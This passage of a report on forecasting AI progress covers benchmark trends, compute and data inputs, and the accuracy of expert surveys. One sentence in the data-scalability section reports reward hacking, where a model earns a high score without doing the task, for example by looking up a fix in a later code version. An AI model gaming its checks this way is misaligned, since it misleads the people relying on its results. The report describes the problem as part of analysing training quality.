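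The frontier rose in a straight line, at the 0.55 units a year quoted earlier, although the calculation doesn't use release dates and so doesn't force a linear trend. The researchers also fitted a conversion from the index to METR's time horizons, and the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons. Under that conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months, close to METR's 131 days. The two measures are not fully independent, because the conversion was fitted to METR's data.

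The researchers chose September 2024 for the backtest to make it a hard test, because OpenAI was about to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, yet the line fitted to earlier results was only slightly too low over the following year. This is encouraging, but a single test over one year can't show how large the error usually is.

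The index also has weaknesses. The researchers think its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models do well on them. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result. Developers can also raise a model's index value by optimising for particular tests, because the benchmarks are public.

ADeLe can be used to fit trends for separate abilities. 21 language models have scores on its scales, and its 18 dimensions can be sorted into ten groups, each with its own frontier and fitted line. The lines fit well for all the groups except attention and scanning, the ability to find relevant details in a mass of material. On the answering-time scale, each level except at the lower end represents ten times as much human work as the one before, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. METR also found exponential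 growth, using different tasks.

Two limitations of the data make the recent end of these trends less certain. First, several model families are missing, notably Claude. Adding them could raise the frontier but not lower it, and if the missing models are mostly recent, the true slope is steeper. Second, the scale's ceiling is level 5, which the frontier has now passed in every group. The newest scores therefore depend on how often strong models make mistakes on questions well within their ability, and on the artificial point described in the previous section. Progress could be slowing or accelerating even if scores appear to climb steadily from 4.5 to 5.5.

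### When doubling times mislead

In the office tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues, task length made surprisingly little difference. They had workers rate answers from 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of task, and counted an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. They then fitted this model to the frontier systems:

log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(task length)

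Across all models, β was −0.27. At the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers success by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the occupational groups, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers applied the same approach to METR's data, they got a β of −1.08, four times as steep. They thought the most likely explanation was that office tasks are more open-ended than METR's, which mostly have definite right answers. They also considered other explanations, including errors in the workers' time estimates.

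A flat curve has a strange effect on doubling times. Newer models raise the whole curve by δ each year. The time needed for the feasible task length to double, at a fixed success rate, is

doubling time = 0.301 × |β| / δ

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The flatter the curve, the shorter the doubling time, even if δ stays the same. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which implies that δ is about 0.36 in log-odds a year. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. With a completely flat curve, any improvement at all would make the doubling time zero.

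Their results for different quality standards illustrate the problem. The doubling time was 1.6 months for work better than an average employee's and 2.7 months for minimally acceptable work, which looks like faster progress at the higher standard. But the failure rate took longer to halve at that standard, 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate, which is the better measure for this kind of work. Anyone quoting a doubling time should also give the slope of the curve.

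The projection of 88% to 97% success by 2030 follows from the same equation. In the third quarter of 2025, models succeeded at about 70% of tasks that take an hour and a half, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Adding 0.36 a year brings the success rate to about 92% by early 2030. However, most of the observed tasks had success rates between 44% and 67%, so the projection depends on a part of the curve with almost no data. A different mathematical form gave similar figures, which supports the projection a little. The tasks were also easier than real work in that the prompt had to contain everything the model needed. The equation doesn't measure how well models would do if they first had to find the right files or question a colleague.

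### Comparing six methods, and a forecast that came due

Most backtests check one method, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six on the same 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Two of the methods use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then convert it to a benchmark score. This measure is either a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers or the main factor common to the benchmarks.

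The researchers sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the frontier models in the next. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the chatbot rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

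Using a general measure as an intermediate step improved forecasts based on release date. An assessor who knows only when a model will be released can therefore do at least as well as one who knows its training computation, which companies now seldom disclose. But some test periods lasted only two months, and errors of eight or nine points over such short periods are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the following year would be.

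The researchers then forecast future scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. They used the chatbot rating because nearly every frontier model had one. They projected that models would reach about 55% with weak elicitation and 85% with strong elicitation by early 2026 (54% and 87% elsewhere in the paper). Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and surrounding software to bring out a model's full ability.

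The higher projection was close to the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was about the best published score at the turn of the year. The lower projection was far below the scores on the benchmark's own leaderboard, where the best models reached about 74% with a minimal agent that gave them little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for reasoning models, and this probably explains much of the shortfall.

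The higher projection's success is also less impressive than it looks, because it may be partly due to two errors that offset each other. The S-curve assumed that a perfect model could score 100%, but the test's faulty checks, mentioned earlier, lower the maximum possible score. Exposure to the test's code during training, on the other hand, raises scores.

### How a measured rate goes wrong

Saturation is easiest to recognise on a percentage scale, where the curve flattens and the measured rate comes out too low. On METR's scale, the intervals widen, as with the 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because it is hard to estimate where a model would fail when it completes nearly every task. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated,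 and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Another sign of saturation is a weakening link between task length and success. On a saturated set of graduate-level science questions, METR found that the best models did hardly any worse on questions that take people longer, so the models' horizons meant little.

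A rate estimated from few data points is unstable, which an assessor can see by leaving out one model at a time. In the worked example, removing the first GPT-4 shortens the doubling time from 137 to 112 days, while removing the November version lengthens it to 151. With only the four frontier models available before GPT-5, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 78 days to more than two and a half years, although the predictions turned out reasonably well. Pimpale and colleagues had scores from only eight models for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. They expected AI to match the human experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

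Weak elicitation lowers a score, and it distorts the rate when elicitation effort varies over time. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple agent, while another team got 62.2% from the same model. If a trend line starts with scores from simple agents and ends with scores from better ones, gains from software will look like gains from the models. If newer models need tools that the tester hasn't provided, the rate will be too low. The simplest check is to compare different published scores for the same model. METR made this comparison when it switched testing software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes.

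Contamination, where test questions or their answers get into the training data, raises scores without a matching gain in ability. A constant amount would mostly raise the level, so contamination inflates the rate only if later models have seen more of the test than earlier ones. That is likely for a public benchmark, since discussions and solutions accumulate online. Scores would then rise faster on old public questions than on new or private ones. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time labels underestimate how long its easier tasks take an outsider, but growing contamination would produce the same pattern. They also tested models on a small set of METR's internal software fixes that no model could have seen. Models did about as well as expected from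 their time horizons when task length was based on how long outside contractors took, which was 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers took.

The choice of start date can matter more than all the statistical uncertainty. METR's horizons double every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Epoch's index rose by 0.44 units a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by 0.71 units a year from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5. The warning sign is a rate that keeps changing in one direction as the start date moves forward, or recent points that all lie on the same side of the long-run line. A later section discusses whether this means that progress has really sped up. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to one of four 40-hour weeks takes 4.9 doublings. Counting from November 2025, AI systems would reach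 that horizon in July 2028 on the trend since 2019, in August 2027 on the trend since 2023, and in February 2027 on the trend since 2024.

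## Adjusting the rate for research effort and data supply

To choose between trend lines that start in different years, an assessor has to identify what drove progress in each period and judge whether it will keep growing. If models improved because developers used several times more computing power each year, progress will slow when developers can no longer afford those increases, even if the trend has been steady so far.

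Computing power, money, researchers and better algorithms affect nearly every domain, so the main reason to adjust the rate differently for each domain is its supply of training data.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold each year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Together these roughly account for the growth in compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. If spending on training stopped rising, compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

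Spending has kept rising so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Researchers are harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) lists staff as the largest cost after compute, but Epoch AI found little public data on how fast that cost was growing.

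Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or train a better model with the same amount. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which is the amount the developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the old methods.

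Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues put it at 2.8 times a year for 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and estimated efficiency growth at about 3 times a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition between suppliers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training (the refinement of a model after its initial training), which earlier estimates mostly missed.

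MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times per year by following the models that reached a fixed level of capability with the least compute. This rate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier, because only developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models.

### Limits on the inputs before 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI expected the main trends to last until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The clusters running them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI saw no single obstacle that would clearly prevent this, though it considered investment a key uncertainty.

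Money now looks like the tightest limit. OpenAI's compute grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry only while their share of the total is small. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five years.

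After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide investment more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies are on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase well short of doubling.

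Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together. These limits needn't hold back the largest training runs immediately, because a single run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. Power is also a constraint. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so an assessor can learn much about the compute available in 2028 from the sites under construction in 2026.

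Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6 times, unless developers compensated by adding chips faster.

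The supply of human writing for training may also run out. The public stock is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, or word fragments, and training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch AI calculates that frontier models could use all of it before 2030 on that trend. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold, which would delay exhaustion by a little over two years at the same growth rate. Epoch AI expects developers to rely increasingly on data that models generate, which works much better in some domains than in others.

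### Data scalability, domain by domain

Much of this new data comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. To judge how far this can go in a domain, an assessor can ask four questions:

1. Can a computer check the answers?
2. Can a simulator generate realistic practice?
3. How much does it cost to have experts write the tasks?
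4. Does the data have to come from the physical world?

Mathematics and code do well on the first question, which is why developers started there. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers led to trillions of tokens of training data. But models can exploit automatic checks. Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*. The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the fix in a later version of the code. Automatic checks are also incomplete, since a test that confirms code works doesn't show whether it is well designed.

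Training models to use office software depends more on simulation. Suppliers build copies of websites and programs for models to practise in. A simple site costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs up to $300,000. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. However, a researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful.

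Each task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $2 million to $20 million. Large developers can easily afford that, and by one estimate the compute used to train on each task costs more than the task itself, at about $2,400. Quality control is harder to scale, because someone has to check that the experts work carefully and don't hand the work to a chatbot. Developers also need a continuing supply of harder tasks as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and developers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

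Robotics does worst on the fourth question. *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry* reports that ThinkAct, a robot-control model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, did roughly 8% better on robotics tasks than models that don't reason. In competitive programming, an early OpenAI reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. The units differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits METR's finding that self-driving improved far more slowly than software skills. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)*, uses robotics as a test of how well AI learns, because people can already operate robot hardware by remote control. If they can do useful work that way, the hardware isn't the only obstacle.

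Long tasks without a clear right answer are also difficult, even when they involve only a computer. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's general capability index, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A grader for such work has to judge whether a report is sound and useful, which is much harder than running a test on a program.

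These four questions can't rank domains precisely. Mathematics and code both have plentiful data, yet Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. Developers' priorities also matter. AI can still progress in domains where data is scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow the automation of work without stopping it.

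### Turning inputs into a rate

Suppose capability in a domain rises by b for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Then

yearly rate = b × log₁₀(compute growth × efficiency growth)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. The base-10 logarithm of 12 is 1.08, so the domain's rate of progress is 1.08b a year. If compute growth slows to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold and the rate drops 28%, to 0.78b.

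The assessor doesn't need to know b, because it cancels out when comparing the two rates. A measured rate of 0.55 units a year, for example, would become about 0.40. The calculation does rest on several assumptions:

- Each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps adding the same amount of capability, even beyond the range of past data.
- A gain in efficiency is worth as much in this domain as the equivalent gain in compute.
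- New compute improves released models without a long delay.
- Efficiency keeps growing at the same pace when compute growth slows.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) rejects the last assumption. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so in the paper's model the logarithm of the yearly growth factor is λ/β times as large for efficiency as for experimental compute. Here λ measures how strongly research responds to compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the example, λ/β is 0.48/0.60, or about 0.8. When compute growth falls from 4 to 2 times a year, its logarithm halves, and so does the logarithm of efficiency growth. Efficiency then grows only 1.7 times a year, and the overall rate falls by 50%.

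The difference changes the projected dates. The table applies each case to METR's doubling time of 131 days and the earlier threshold of four 40-hour weeks, as if the growth rates held from November 2025.

| Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Yearly rate | Doubling time | Four-week horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.08b | 131 days | August 2027 |
| 2× | 3× | 0.78b | 182 days | May 2028 |
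| 2× | 1.7× | 0.54b | 262 days | June 2029 |

Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Starting from the older seven-month doubling time, they projected that the slowdown would delay 50% reliability on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% reliability by seven years. They acknowledge that compute may not be the only limit on research. If the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, a compute slowdown would have a smaller effect.

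Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found experimental evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. They removed modern techniques from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most techniques had cut compute by less than half. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few older ones that save more compute as scale increases.

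Ho takes this result seriously but points out that the LSTM experiments used less than a millionth of the compute the researchers extrapolated to. Ho adds that AI improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. That is hard to explain if efficiency depends entirely on scale. For a fall in compute growth from 4 times to 2 times, 28% to 50% is a reasonable range.

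Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters even if efficiency doesn't depend on compute. At Ho's lower figure of 2 times a year, the same fall in compute growth cuts the rate of progress by 33%. At the upper figure of 50 times, the cut is 13%, because compute accounts for a much smaller share of the total.

### Counting the same growth twice

An observed rate already includes the effect of past growth in inputs. Suppose scores in a domain rose 10 points a year while effective compute grew 12-fold a year. An assessor who raises the projection to 12 points because compute is growing quickly has counted that growth twice, since projecting 10 points already means assuming that effective compute will keep growing 12-fold a year. Only a change in the growth of an input, or in how much that input helps, justifies an adjustment. If the assessor expects compute growth to fall from 4-fold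 to 2-fold a year, the projected rate in the example above falls to between 5 and 7.2 points a year.

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include better data, because they measure whatever progress remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling this remainder "algorithmic" is misleading, since most of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of model design and data by combining old and new designs with old and new training sets. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages popular on Reddit, to a much larger and more carefully filtered set from 2025. Data seemed to account for most of the gain, though Patel and Han warn against a naive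 reading of the result. An assessor who assumes that efficiency will triple each year and then adds a bonus for better data is probably counting some progress twice.

The same mistake can make a projection too low. If robots have improved slowly because data is scarce, their measured rate already reflects the scarcity, and lowering it again would count the scarcity twice. A new simulator that gave robots realistic practice would be a reason to raise the rate. When a domain has too few results for its own trend, the assessor may borrow a general rate for language models. Lowering that rate for scarce data is appropriate, because it comes largely from domains with plentiful data.

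### How well inputs have predicted progress

Compute has been fairly predictable. Epoch AI points out that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately. Predicting capability from compute works best within a family of models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, so the next tenfold increase in compute may lengthen the time horizon by a smaller factor than the last one did.

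Across all model families the link is much weaker. Training compute explains 45% of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Compute also predicts scores better in some domains than in others. In the backtest by Zhang and colleagues, estimates based on compute held up on most benchmarks but were too low for mathematical reasoning.

Predictions based on training compute underestimated the gains from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch thinks o1 used less than 20% more training compute, yet its gain on GPQA matched what 9 times as much would be expected to produce. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, though individual results ranged from 1 to 100. If training compute grows 5 times a year, it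 takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. Some of the measured gain comes from longer thinking rather than reasoning training, because reasoning models use far more compute when they answer.

The benefit of reasoning models differed between domains, roughly in line with data scalability. It was large in contest mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and close to zero on a test of creative writing and on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. However, reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended answers, even though such answers are hard to grade. An assessor in 2024 could have used the four questions to predict where the gains would be largest, but not how large they would be.

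OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more effort into post-training, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 still scored about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Effective compute can account for this unexpected result only after the fact, by counting it as a gain in efficiency.

Inputs are an even poorer guide to when progress in a new ability will begin. In 2025 Epoch AI gave an example of a task on which AI had shown little improvement with scale: proving a substantial new theorem without help. It thought success before 2030 was plausible, and AI systems proved such a theorem in 2026.

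*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's figures, forecasts from inputs that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Until then, developers can expand reinforcement learning faster than their total compute budgets. If it starts at 5% of the budget and grows tenfold each year while the budget grows fourfold, it reaches 78% after three years and can then grow little faster than the budget. The forecast period has begun, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still described progress on its capability index since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

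## Asking human experts, and how accurate they have been

Projections based on trends or inputs can miss a change in method, as predictions from training compute missed the gains from reasoning models. People who work in the field may hear of such a change before it affects any score. Researchers have collected experts' forecasts in surveys and contests since at least 2016, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show how accurate they have been.

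Survey designers usually ask for the level expected at a future date rather than for a rate. The assessor then divides the expected gain by the number of years to get the rate.

At the end of 2024, for example, the website AI Digest asked people how well AI would do a year later on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The best score at the time was 24.5% and the median forecast was 60%, a rise of about 1.5 in log-odds. Epoch AI gives the eventual score as 72.6%, a rise of about 2.1, so the median forecast put the rate of progress roughly a quarter too low.

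### Whom to ask

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and could then revise their answers.

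By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

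An expert's profession also seems to matter little. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the institute's current monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In the first three rounds, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

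Individual experts disagree much more. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science, including how likely it was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. With only five or six experts, the median could easily have been 40% or 80%. An assessor therefore gains more from asking many people than from balancing their professions.

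Asking experts for written numbers also helps. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor who has run forecasting contests, thought in 2022 that experts had underestimated progress even more than the contestants had. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that AI experts in the 2022 tournament had done better than the superforecasters. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament offered small rewards for accuracy. He thinks the extra effort experts made in the tournament explains part of the difference, though experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

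The best-informed people can't always take part. One entrant commented under Steinhardt's article that they had withdrawn from a question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### A score at a date, or a date for a score

A survey can ask experts what score AI will reach by a given date or when it will reach a given score. Both questions should imply the same rate of progress, but in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 they implied different rates. Panellists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

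The first answer implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so at that pace AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching 8 hours only in 2030 implies that the doubling time lengthens to about three years almost as soon as 2026 ends. Superforecasters were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028. The medians of two questions may not match any one person's answers, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. Still, an assessor who used only the first question would get a rate about five times as fast as one who used only the second. A good survey would ask both questions and show respondents the rate their answers imply.

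Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues note that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to take 69 years. Even when the definition stayed the same, different phrasing moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Opinion changed by a similar amount between the previous year's survey and this one, as the median date for outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

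Researchers can also misread the answers to an unusual question they wrote themselves. LEAP's panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in November 2025 to describe a predicted share of votes. An expert who thought rapid progress almost impossible, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose it, would have answered 25%.

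The 2026 survey avoided this problem in its question about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The panel will again be the judge, but this time the experts estimated the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, 2050 as the most likely midpoint.

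### Baselines and scoring rules

Forecasters tend to start from whatever current value the organisers give them, so an outdated value lowers their forecasts. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a case from their AI Digest survey. They told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking tasks, was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the stated score, and the outcome was 82%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, so the old baseline may account for half of the 20-point error.

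The survey also used an outdated baseline for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The baseline was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, so correcting the baseline still leaves most of the error.

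Sometimes the baseline and the outcome come from different testers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's baseline was OpenAI's score of 24% for its o3 model. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%. An assessor who calculated a rate from the 24% baseline and the later score would have underestimated progress, even if the later score was accurate.

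The software used to collect forecasts can also influence them. A participant in a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind recalled that the site displayed the current score and limited how wide a range people could give. The participant suspected that displaying the score had led poorly informed forecasters to give answers closer to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the evidence from Cybench. Giving respondents several dated scores would at least let them see how fast the score has been rising.

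Respondents also need to know exactly which results will count. Steinhardt's contest asked for the best score in June 2023 on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, which turned out to be 69.6%. Soon afterwards, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it run programs. Commenters disagreed about whether such a result should count, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The two scores differ by about 15 points, nearly as much as the previous year's gain of 18.

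Telling people the maximum score would prevent some impossible forecasts. RE-Bench has no obvious ceiling because a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution. Epoch AI estimated the highest possible average at 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher averages.

### Combining the answers

Taking the median is the simplest way to combine forecasts, and it works well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was probably a little more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules. Even so, an assessor should calculate the trend first and then ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

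A median forecast can look accurate by accident. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The overall median was close to the outcome only because it combined answers from before the announcement, whose median was about 30 points too low, with later answers, whose median was about 10 points too high. When important news arrives during a survey, the organisers should report the earlier and later answers separately.

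The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's overall forecast was the median of the respondents' individual medians. This gives a single number but ignores how uncertain each person was. LEAP also pools its panellists' full probability distributions. The pooled distribution is wide if individuals are unsure or if they confidently disagree, and both are good reasons for caution.

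Letting experts discuss their forecasts doesn't always make them more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated what the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. The experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters but lowered them during the discussions. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in 2023 on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, that both groups finished at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a rate that would take them from $100 million to $1 billion in less than two years. The experts' first estimates were closer to this trend than their final ones.

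### The early contests and the 2022 tournament

In 2021, Steinhardt asked superforecasters on Hypermind to predict progress on two tests of language models. The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach 13% by June 2022 and saw almost no chance of it exceeding 20%, but the actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the actual score was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did.

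Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following summer, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% against a result of 86.4%. Steinhardt calculated at the time that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

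Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts. Most of the expected sources of improvement had appeared, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two questions are too few to establish a forecaster's skill, but others can check more of a forecast when the forecaster publishes reasons as well as a number.

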